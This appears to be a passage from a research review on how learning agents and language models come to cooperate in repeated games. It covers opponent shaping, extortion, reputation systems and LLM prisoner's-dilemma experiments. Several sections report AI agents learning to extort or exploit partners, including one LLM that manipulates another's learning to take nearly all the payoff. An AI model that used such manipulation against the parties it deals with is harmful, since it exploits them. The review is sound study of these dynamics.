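When two LOLA agents interact, each wrongly predicts that the other will learn in the ordinary way, when the other is also trying to influence it. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because the agents assume they can shape a partner without having to adapt to being shaped themselves. The basic method also needs access to the parameters of the partner's policy, which a shop would not have for its supplier.

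### How extortion can turn into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed both requirements by letting the agent observe its partner learning. The partner plays a batch of games, updates its policy, and plays another batch. The learning-aware agent observes the whole sequence and is trained to maximise its total reward across all the games. This makes the partner's learning part of the environment, so the agent can learn by trial and error how its actions in early games affect the partner's actions in later ones.

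These agents learned to extort ordinary learners. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and its partner lost 1. For example, an agent might cooperate in three out of four rounds with a partner who always cooperates, and less often with a partner who defects. When the partner always cooperates, the agent averages 1.25 points per round and the partner 0.5. That is still more than the partner would get from mutual defection, so a learner that follows its own reward will keep cooperating. William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies of this kind in 2012.

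The researchers then let two extortionate agents play each other, and both became cooperative. An extortionate policy rewards the partner for cooperating more, so when both agents have one, each pushes the other towards cooperation and neither can keep the larger share.

Groups made up only of learning-aware agents did not reach cooperation. If they started out defecting, they kept defecting, because each agent updated its policy too slowly for the others to observe it learning. Cooperation emerged in groups that also contained ordinary learners. The learning-aware agents switched from permanent defection to extortion by playing against the ordinary learners, and then from extortion to cooperation by playing against one another.

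Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's success in the same way. A LOLA agent simulates its partner as an ordinary learner that starts from the partner's current policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated partner stays close to the real one, which is also trying to shape others, and the two agents learn to cooperate. If it looks twenty steps ahead, the simulated partner drifts too far from the real one. The agents then learn only to extort, and two of them do badly together.

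The researchers also tried a richer game, CleanUp-lite, in which two players collect apples that grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player would rather leave it to the other. Players can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for a few steps. Learning-aware agents got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning and zap less. The ordinary learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the rival methods. When two learning-aware agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly.

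Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to cooperate in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma without building separate slow and fast learners. Each agent is a neural network that reads the whole history of the current game, so it can adjust its play from round to round without any change to the network. Training changes the network between games. During training, each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed partner whose play was set by five randomly chosen probabilities. The agent was never told which kind of partner it faced.

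The researchers tested the explanation one link at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed partners. It learned to work out during a game what kind of partner it faced, and to play the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adjusts to whatever its partner does will also adjust to unfair treatment.
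3. They let two extortionate agents train against each other. Each drew the other into more cooperation during the games, and training then made the change permanent.

Two further experiments removed parts of the set-up, and in both the agents ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents knew at the start of each game whom they faced. The other had no fixed partners. The result with known partners is more informative because those agents met as much variety as in the original set-up. An agent that knows its partner's identity can use one policy for fixed partners and another for learners, and it doesn't need to adjust to the learners during play. The result without fixed partners is harder to interpret because that experiment also left out some preliminary training.

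### Valuing the partner's payoff

Another way to get cooperation is to build a forecast of the partner's behaviour directly into the agent's choice. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, have the agent predict, for each move a it might make, which move m(a) its partner will make. The agent then scores the combination of its own move a and the partner's move b as

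Q(a, b) + α · Q(m(a), a)

Q(a, b) is what the agent itself expects to earn. The second term uses the same function with the roles swapped. It is what the agent would earn in its partner's position if it made the predicted move m(a) and faced a. The weight α sets how much the second term counts.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the victim gets 0. When α = 1, the designers have made the agent count its partner's payoff as equal to its own. In a single round with a partner who is sure to cooperate, cooperating therefore scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4. If the partner is sure to defect, cooperating scores 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting scores 1 + 1 = 2. The agent cooperates in both cases because of how it weighs its partner's payoff, which is much closer to caring about the other party than to calculating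 that good conduct will benefit the agent itself.

Such an agent is easy to exploit. Against an opponent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, it averaged 0.7 points while the opponent averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore also gave the agent a hostile policy, which counts the partner's payoff as a loss. The agent adds up how much less the partner's moves bring than a cooperative partner's would. When the total passes a threshold, the agent is hostile for a set number of rounds and then cooperates again. Switching this way, the agent and a PPO opponent together earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points per round, while two PPO agents earned 2.

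The switching rule probably contributes more to the cooperation than the prediction model does. Both players move at the same time in this game, so the partner can't respond to the agent's current move, and the model can learn only which moves tend to occur together. The threat that keeps the PPO agent cooperative comes from the switching rule, which was written by hand.

Switching helped less in CleanUp-lite, where defection is harder to define. The joint reward was 14 for two PPO agents, 16 for a PPO agent paired with the switching agent, and 18 for a PPO agent paired with the purely cooperative one. These differences may not be meaningful, because results varied considerably between runs. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative agents played each other.

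### Shaping a language model

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what another agent learns to do. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can shape another in this way. The experiments used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model, which chose each move by writing a single letter. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated after every game of twenty rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

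Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played chicken and a stag hunt. In chicken, going straight beats a partner who swerves, but the result is disastrous if both go straight. In a stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can hunt a hare alone for a smaller reward. The table gives average points per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners (each) | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
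|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's payoffs changed | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the partner ended up with 0.10 points, though it could have had at least 1 by always defecting. This is worse for the partner than extortion, which leaves the victim some reason to cooperate. The shaper exploited a weakness in how its partner learned. It cut its cooperation sharply at first, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. An ordinary learner that received a summary of the current game had no such success, so extra information did not explain the result.

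Shaping is most useful in the stag hunt, because both players want the same outcome and only have trouble coordinating on it. The last row is weaker evidence for cooperation, because Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. The shaper then got its partner to cooperate. A shaper that gains more by exploiting its partner will apparently do so. The partner in these experiments updated its weights after every game, so this exact attack would not work on a deployed model with fixed weights.

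### Reputation under a fixed rule

All these methods deal with one partner at a time, and most assume that the agent will meet the same partner again. In larger groups, an agent may have to rely on reputations.

The simplest design gives every agent a good or bad label and updates it by a rule the experimenters choose. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) uses stern judging, one of the leading eight norms. It also describes an earlier finding by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues that adding such labels is not enough to make learning agents cooperate. At the start of training, agents don't treat good and bad partners differently, so they gain nothing by earning a good label.

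Two additions fixed this. The first was to include some agents that already followed the rule and never learned, so that a good reputation was beneficial from the start of training. The second was an extra reward for what the agent would earn against a copy of itself.

That extra reward is largely enough to produce cooperation on its own. In one of the games that Orzan and colleagues studied, two players have 4 coins each and can put them in a common pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. If both contribute, they end up with 6 each, and if neither does, they keep 4. A lone contributor gets 3 and the other player 7. Suppose the real and imagined payoffs count equally. Against a partner who contributes, contributing is worth (6 + 6)/2 = 6 and keeping the coins (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5. Against a partner who doesn't, the values are 4.5 and 4. Contributing is better in both cases, whatever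 anyone's reputation, so an agent may cooperate under this scheme without guarding its reputation.

### Learning how to judge

In later systems, the agents learn which behaviour deserves a good rating. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 400 agents on a grid, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In the paper's method, LR2, each agent has one neural network that decides whether to cooperate and another that rates its neighbours from 0 to 1. The agent adjusts its ratings based on what it earns after its neighbours respond to them.

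The agents still have a built-in reason to want a good reputation. If r is an agent's payoff from the game and P its reputation, it learns from the reward

βr + (1 − β)Pr

When β is one half, an agent that earned 4 points learns from a reward of 4 if its reputation is perfect and only 2 if it is zero. To see how much this matters, Ren and colleagues also trained agents that could see reputations but whose rewards did not depend on them. The table gives the share of cooperative moves at the end of training. Mutual cooperation gave 1 point and mutual defection 0 throughout.

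| | Lone defector gets 1.1, victim loses 0.1 | Lone defector gets 1.3, victim loses 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reputation visible only | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

When the temptation to defect was small, seeing reputations was enough for agents to cooperate. When it was larger, cooperation depended entirely on the built-in reward. Fixed norms did not produce cooperation on this grid either. LR2 agents learned to rate defectors near zero, and cooperators gathered in clusters that defectors found hard to break into. Agents also received a penalty for rating a neighbour differently than others did. A mild penalty worked best, and a heavy one gave the worst results when the temptation to defect was strong.

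*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in LR2's formula: it scales losses as well as gains. For example, an agent that helps and gets nothing back may lose 0.3 points. The formula counts the full loss if the agent has a perfect reputation but only half if its reputation is zero, so training discourages helping most strongly in the agents with the best reputations.

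In the COOPER system, agents are connected in a social network and share ratings with their neighbours. One part of each agent combines the ratings from neighbours, a second revises a partner's rating after playing with them, and a third uses the ratings to choose a move. All three parts learn only from points earned in the game, with no reward for reputation.

A COOPER agent did well when it joined a group that already used reputations. In one test, the nine other agents defected against anyone rated below 0.5. The newcomer cooperated until its rating passed 0.5, and the others began to cooperate with it. It then rated them more highly, the better ratings spread, and they began cooperating with one another. The group earned more in total than it did with newcomers trained by PPO, LR2 or two other reputation methods. In a mixed group, the COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with partners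 who helped everyone regardless of reputation, as an agent trying to increase its own total earnings would.

When ten COOPER agents learned together from scratch, they cooperated 72.6% of the time in a network with a few well-connected members. PPO agents ended up defecting. Cooperation failed entirely when the researchers removed the part of COOPER that learns from direct experience, and it decreased when they removed gossip.

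However, the agents' learned behavior doesn't look much like a norm. In a network where every agent is connected to every other, an agent lowers its rating of a partner by about 1 if it has just cooperated with that partner, and raises it by about 1 if it has just defected. Because agents cooperate with highly rated partners and defect against poorly rated ones, two of them alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

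Song and colleagues argue that this pattern is stable. In their simplified two-player example, a player who helps loses 0.3 points and the recipient gains 0.5, so each earns 0.2 in one round and nothing in the next. A player who defects in a cooperative round gets 0.5, then loses 0.3 in the following round, for the same total of 0.2. But a player who defected in every round would average 0.25 points per round, compared with 0.1 for a player who followed the pattern. Under the rules as stated, the partner would still cooperate every other round, because its rating depends on its own last move. The ratings in the two-player version therefore make players alternate between cooperating and defecting, but don't protect them against a partner who always defects. The full system also has gossip from third parties, which might prevent this.

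### Tracing reward through other people's opinions

Agents learning by trial and error have trouble linking their actions to rewards that come through reputation. When an agent helps somebody today, the recipient may praise it, which leads a third party to treat it better next week. By then the agent has done many other things, and it is hard to identify which action led to the reward using ordinary trial-and-error methods.

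Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, have the agent build models of how the others act and how they judge, using only what everyone can observe. It can then calculate the effect of its conduct one link at a time:

own action → recipient's report → own reputation → next donor's action → own reward

Suppose giving 0.10 more raises the agent's reputation by 0.05, and this makes a later donor give 0.04 more. If each unit given is worth 3 to the person who receives it, the agent gets back 0.12 for the 0.10 it gave, so giving more is worthwhile even with only one later donor. The method multiplies the effects along each path through the group, then adds the results. The agent also uses this method to decide what to say about others.

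In the hardest test, some partners always defected, while others gave more when both they and the recipient had good reputations. The learner had to protect its own reputation and praise partners so that they would give more. It earned 99% of a benchmark based on full cooperation. LR2 and TD3 (a standard method for choosing amounts on a continuous scale) gave almost nothing.

This comes close to answering whether a predicted reaction causes a choice, because the agent's training signal depends on its predictions of what others will do. When no pair of agents met more than once, the agent's earnings fell to 79% of the benchmark. It still used reputation to choose whom to help, but it gave the same report about everyone. An agent gains little from praising or criticising a partner it will never meet again.

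The other agents in these tests followed fixed scripts, so the experiments show that one learner can work out an existing reputation system and benefit from it, but they do not show how a group would develop one. The method also does not make the learner kind. In a prisoner's dilemma against partners who used stern judging, the learner exploited those in good standing by defecting while they cooperated, which earned it 5 points.

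### Beyond small games

Several of these results weaken in slightly more realistic settings. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* reports that LOLA often fails to learn reciprocity when the policies are neural networks, especially if the agent has to infer its partner's policy from behaviour. LOLA may also respond differently to two policies that behave identically if their parameters differ.

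Cooperation among COOPER agents was also lower in larger groups, falling from 72.6% with ten agents to 39.8% with thirty and 33.6% with sixty. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes too long to reach everyone, but all three groups had the same number of training steps, and the larger ones may have needed more. The agents in those runs reported ratings honestly. When the group of ten could misreport them, cooperation fell to 47%.

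Most of the simulations also give the players one fixed set of payoffs. Orzan and colleagues varied how much the common pot grew, so that contributing was sometimes best for everybody and sometimes a waste. Each agent got only a noisy reading of the current growth rate. The agents then cooperated much less, even in games where contributing was in each agent's own interest. A shop's agent would usually face similar uncertainty, since it rarely knows exactly what a supplier stands to gain or lose.

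More capable agents could also cooperate less. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained always played exactly 100 rounds, and a player who could reason backwards from the last round would defect throughout. The researchers say that 100 rounds is long enough to work like an endless game for networks as small as theirs, but a language model that can count the rounds might behave differently.

Weis and colleagues nevertheless expect their explanation to apply to large models, which already adjust to what they read in a conversation and have trained on very varied material. That makes such models adaptable, but not necessarily cooperative. In the experiments, agents cooperated only after training against others that were trying to exploit them. The frozen agent, which had learned to adapt but had never had that training, was extorted. A language model that readily accommodates whoever it is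 dealing with could be extorted too.

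## Experiments in which language models meet the same partner again

The simulated agents had to learn from their own scores that partners react, but a language model's training text already describes such reactions. It includes many stories of merchants who lost customers by cheating them, and probably many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma. So a model may cooperate because it predicts that the partner will respond, or only because people in such texts usually cooperate. Researchers have tried to distinguish these two reasons by changing how much the partner will be able to respond.

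### How the experiments work

The experimenter describes a prisoner's dilemma in a prompt, where the moves usually have neutral labels such as L and R instead of "cooperate" and "defect". The prompt gives the points for each combination of moves and lists what both players have done so far, and the model names its next move. The opponent can be another model, a person, or a short program that plays a fixed strategy such as tit for tat. Programs are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly how they would have reacted to a different move.

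The prompt may also say how long the game will last. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested language models with an experimental design from research on people. In some sessions, there is a fixed chance of another round after each one, and in others, the players know the number of rounds from the start. Theory predicts that selfish players will cooperate more when another round is more likely, and not at all in a round they know is the last.

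Most of the studies below use the same payoffs as Jung and colleagues. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The threshold for grim trigger is therefore again a 1/2 chance of another round.

### Grudges and forgiveness in older models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models, all released by 2023, play ten-round games. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated with it in the first round and defected in every later round.

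GPT-4's continued defection looks like a grudge, but it also scored the most points. The program kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 got 10 points a round by defecting instead of the 8 it would have got by cooperating. When the researchers told it beforehand that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. It started to forgive when they mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. It did not change its play in the last round, or when they varied the chance of another round. Its retaliation therefore seems to have depended on what the partner had already done, and little on what the partner might do next.

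The researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. This helped most in a game where two players want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. If they meet, one gets 10 points and the other 7, and if they don't, both get nothing. Against a program that alternated between the two activities, GPT-4 could predict the pattern from the fifth round, yet it kept choosing its own favourite. When it had to predict first, it began alternating too.

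Then 195 people played both games against GPT-4. In the evening-out game, having GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own clearly improved coordination and raised people's scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, it raised mutual cooperation only slightly and left scores about the same. This difference makes sense because knowing where a partner will go tells you where to go, while knowing a partner's next move in a prisoner's dilemma gives you no reason to cooperate. The useful prediction there is how the partner will react afterwards, which GPT-4 was not prompted to make.

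Some other models of the same period were more forgiving. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 readily forgave opponents that defected less than about 30% of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent cooperated every time, in which case it nearly always cooperated.

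A random opponent doesn't react to the other player's moves, so defecting in every round would have earned the most. The models didn't know this at the start, but they had a hundred rounds to notice. So the experiment is better evidence of how lenient these models were than of whether they foresaw reactions.

Some of the apparent forgiveness came from trouble with long prompts. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within about ten rounds. If its prompt contained the full history, it gradually returned to cooperating, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. When Fontana and colleagues showed it only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that the length of the history also affects some newer models, but that Llama-3.3-70B, answering without written reasoning, cooperated in practically every round of the prisoner's dilemma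 whether it saw no earlier rounds or eighty.

### Tournaments with a stated chance of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found much better evidence that a model can take the future into account. They ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI and Google played against ten classic strategies, including tit for tat and grim trigger. Each prompt stated the payoffs, the history of the match, the chance it would end after each round, and the goal of maximising the total score. The model had to write out its reasons before choosing a move.

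The first six tournaments had 24 players, two of each kind, and everyone played everyone else. Each tournament had five phases. Strategies that scored above average in one phase got more copies in the next, and those that scored below average got fewer. The table shows how often the models cooperated in the five runs that differed only in the models and the chance of ending.

| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
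|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2% | 96% |

When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.3 rounds on average, and no threat of retaliation is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had died out by the third phase. Because the matches were so short, these figures mostly reflect opening moves. Gemini can't have been retaliating in those moves, since no other player had done anything to it yet.

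A sixth tournament put a randomly playing agent back into the population in every phase, and both models became more forgiving. The seventh added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and removed most of the classic strategies. After a round in which the partner had exploited it, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Each model started with four copies in a population of twenty. Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three, so Claude did better than GPT-4o mini despite being more forgiving.

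Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify about a tenth of the nearly 32,000 written reasons. Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in about 95% of its reasons, and OpenAI's models did so in 76% of theirs. Both discussed the opponent in about three quarters of their reasons. In the runs with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 63% of the sampled decisions where it mentioned the match's possible length and 82% of those where it didn't. In one match, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance of ending but cooperated anyway, in the hope of building trust.

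Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the written reasoning determines the move. Their best example is an error Gemini made in the 75% run. It calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, which is the right answer for a 25% chance of ending, then argued for cooperation on that basis and cooperated. This was the only sampled case in that run where it mentioned the horizon and still cooperated. The example fits their view well, but a model already inclined to cooperate could also have produced a number to match. Each tournament ran only once, so small differences in survival may be luck, though the drop from 77% to 2% is too large for luck to explain.

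### Why the horizon often makes no difference

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, got what looks like the opposite result. They asked each model fifty times for its first-round move. They also described each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round and asked for the next move, fifty times per outcome. From these five sets of answers, they could work out how the model would fare against any partner without running whole matches. They never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma in the prompt, and they told the models to reply with a single letter.

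The researchers then added a sentence saying that the interaction had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy didn't change at all, and Llama-3.3-70B's didn't change meaningfully. GPT-4o still opened with cooperation and changed only how often it cooperated after mutual defection, though not in a consistent direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from almost always cooperating in the first round to doing so less than half the time. GPT-5 still opened with cooperation but became less likely to restore it after either player had defected.

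Other versions of the prompt help explain this. The table shows how many times out of fifty each model cooperated in the first round.

| Model | Only one round | "Several rounds" | 50% chance of ending | Several rounds, plus "Maximize your own number of points" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 41 | fewer than 25 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
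| GPT-5 | 0 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Four of the five models cooperated far less when the prompt said there would be no further interaction, so they evidently consider whether they might meet the partner again. But the probability of another meeting didn't affect Claude's or GPT-4o's opening move, as long as there was some chance of one.

That is less unreasonable than it sounds, because grim trigger can still just about sustain cooperation even at a 50% chance of ending. Pal and colleagues therefore never tested a horizon at which a selfish player would have to stop cooperating. Their result mostly agrees with the tournaments over the range both cover. In the tournaments, when the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, GPT-4o mini's cooperation fell by less than a point and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by eight. The dramatic change came only at 75%.

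A careful player should still have become less trusting as games became likely to end sooner. Claude's strategy was to defect after being exploited and cooperate otherwise, even after mutual defection. A partner who always defects against this strategy gets 5 points, then 1, then 5, then 1. That averages 3 points a round in an endless game, the same as cooperating. But if the game may end after any round, the defector benefits from getting the 5 first. With a 50% chance of ending after each round, always defecting against Claude earns 7.3 points per game on average, while cooperating earns 6.

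The choice of model explains part of the remaining difference. In both studies, Google's models cooperated less as the horizon shortened, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not. Reasoning may account for this in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 work through a problem before answering, even when the visible answer is one letter. It can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o mini wrote out its reasons in the tournaments and still didn't cooperate less when the horizon was shorter.

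Prompts matter at least as much. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always when told to maximise their own points, while GPT-5 went on cooperating. The instruction should have changed nothing, because all the prompts in the table already said that the reward was the model's own points, added up over all the rounds when there was more than one. The three models that switched seem to have read it as a request to play selfishly and equated that with defecting, the same mistake Qwen3-8B made in its algebra. GPT-4 had shown a similar sensitivity to wording. Pal and colleagues report that it defected in every round once Akata and colleagues mentioned any chance of the game ending, however small.

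How often a model cooperates also depends on its opponents, because a model that retaliates will cooperate less among defectors. With the chance of ending held at 10%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time among the classic strategies and 93% in the tournament with the other two language models. Opponents' behavior can't explain the results of Pal and colleagues, whose models answered questions about a described round and had no live opponent.

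### When the last round is known

A known last round gives a cleaner test than a probability of another round, because defecting in the last round scores higher whatever the partner does. Pal and colleagues had the five models play one another. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every game, while the other four still cooperated throughout.

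*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, most of them newer, and found that they ended the game in many different ways. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth and never cooperated in the tenth. The reasons that Gemini 3 models wrote often mentioned trust and reputation until the ninth round and then turned to defection. Kreps and his co-authors expected this pattern from selfish players who each think the other might be a reciprocator.

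Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated close to 100% of the time at the start and 57% of the time in the tenth and last round, when people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that the model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but allows that it may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. A player can see that nothing follows round ten without reasoning backwards, though, so fear of retaliation is an unlikely explanation for cooperating in that round. A norm of fairness, which appears in the model's written reasons, is more likely. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

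These habits can change sharply from one generation to the next. Cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models. The newest models Affonso tested date from early 2026, and their successors may play differently.

Experiments can also remove the partner's response by repeatedly changing the partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. The largest drop among the language models was Gemma's, from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, while Llama and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners. High cooperation by these models is therefore poor evidence that they expected anything in return.

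### Reasoning models and selfish play

Several studies from 2025 found that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025) first had models reason step by step or reflect on their answers in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to put into a common pot. They then compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in six games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish norm violations. Tewolde and colleagues cite this result and work by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) as evidence that reasoning models free-ride more.

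How to interpret lower cooperation depends on whether the players will meet again. In one game that Tewolde and colleagues use, each of three players gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. If only one player keeps its contribution, it gets 2 points and the other two get 1 each. If they play once, keeping the contribution earns more whatever the others do. A model trying to maximise its own points should therefore keep its contribution more reliably when it reasons first. Lower cooperation in a single round is no sign that the model overlooks other players' reactions, because they have no later round in which to react. The more recent models in *CoopEval* defected in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reasoned first, and playing repeatedly with the same partner restored some cooperation.

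Li and Shirado report that groups with more reasoning models gained less over repeated interactions. But a low group total doesn't prove that any one player miscalculated. In the three-player game, a free rider gets 2 points a round while the other two keep contributing, compared with 1.5 if it joins in. It loses out only if the others respond by withholding their own contributions, which leaves everyone with 1. We would need to know how the others would have responded to tell whether a reasoning model was short-sighted or correctly judged that they would tolerate free riding.

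Models that reason can still cooperate. GPT-5 defected whenever the game had one round but cooperated when there were several, even when told to maximise its points. Reasoning models seem to stop cooperating when they consider only the current round, as Qwen3-8B did before its reminder.

### Have the models just read the answers?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the prisoner's dilemma is one of the most written-about games, so a model could recognise it and produce the right move without working out how anyone will react. Gemini's stated reasons in the tournaments include tit for tat's past success. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) also notes the possibility of a Clever Hans effect when researchers use models as stand-ins for human thinking. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading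 its questioner's body language.

Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that memory would have helped little in their tournaments, because the matches ended at random, some opponents played randomly, and nobody had published results for these models playing one another. The models therefore could not have recalled the winning strategy, but they may still have remembered a rule of thumb. Textbooks on the subject explain that cooperation makes sense in a long relationship and defection in a very short one, and a model that applied this advice would behave much as Gemini did.

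Disguising the game makes it harder to recognise. Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and presented the same payoffs as a cooking competition or a joint project. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all versions. Affonso randomised the labels, and Pal and colleagues used only L and R as labels. But a model might still recognise the game from its payoffs alone, because 3, 0, 5 and 1 are the values Robert Axelrod used in his famous computer tournaments around 1980.

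Pal and colleagues also asked the models for moves based on the last two rounds instead of one, a case the research literature covers much less. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5, but not Gemini or Llama, still produced strategies that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves and that no partner can profitably exploit in an endless game.

The payoffs also varied. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points and mutual defection gave each x points, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 10 + x and the cooperator got nothing. As x rises from 1 to 9, cooperation becomes harder to sustain, and at x = 10 it no longer has any benefit, because two defectors earn as much as two cooperators. The prompt barely changes between x = 9 and x = 10. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama opened with cooperation all 50 times at x = 10, as if following a rule to start by cooperating. GPT-5 did so 48 times at x =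 9 but only 8 times at x = 10, so it must have compared the payoffs from cooperating and defecting.

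## Experiments with strangers, public records and gossip

If a shop buys from a supplier only once and doesn't pay, it has no future deliveries from that supplier to lose, but others may hear about it. To study this situation, researchers give language models a new partner in every round, along with some account of how that partner treated others. A model can use these records to decide whom to trust, and it can also protect its own record, because later partners will read it.

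### The same dilemmas under six sets of rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with its reasoning switched off. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player game with a common pot.

The third was the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, both earn it. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns that price minus $2. Two sellers at $5 earn $5 each, but if one drops to $4, that seller earns $6. The other seller then does better by dropping to $3, and so on until both are at $2.

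In the fourth, a trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a second player decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns. If the investor hands over the money and the second player shares, both get 10 points. If the second player keeps everything instead, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

The models first played each game once. In other versions, they played repeatedly with the same partner, or met new partners and saw a record of each partner's last three rounds. An extended record also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done (higher-order reputation information). The prompts for all the repeated versions gave an 80% chance of another round.

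The last two versions relied on agreements. A mediator could play for any player who delegated to it, and a contract could attach payments to each move. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The columns for single games show average payoffs on the same scale.

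| Rules | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Common pot | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round only | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Same partner | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| New partners, simple record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| New partners, extended record | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
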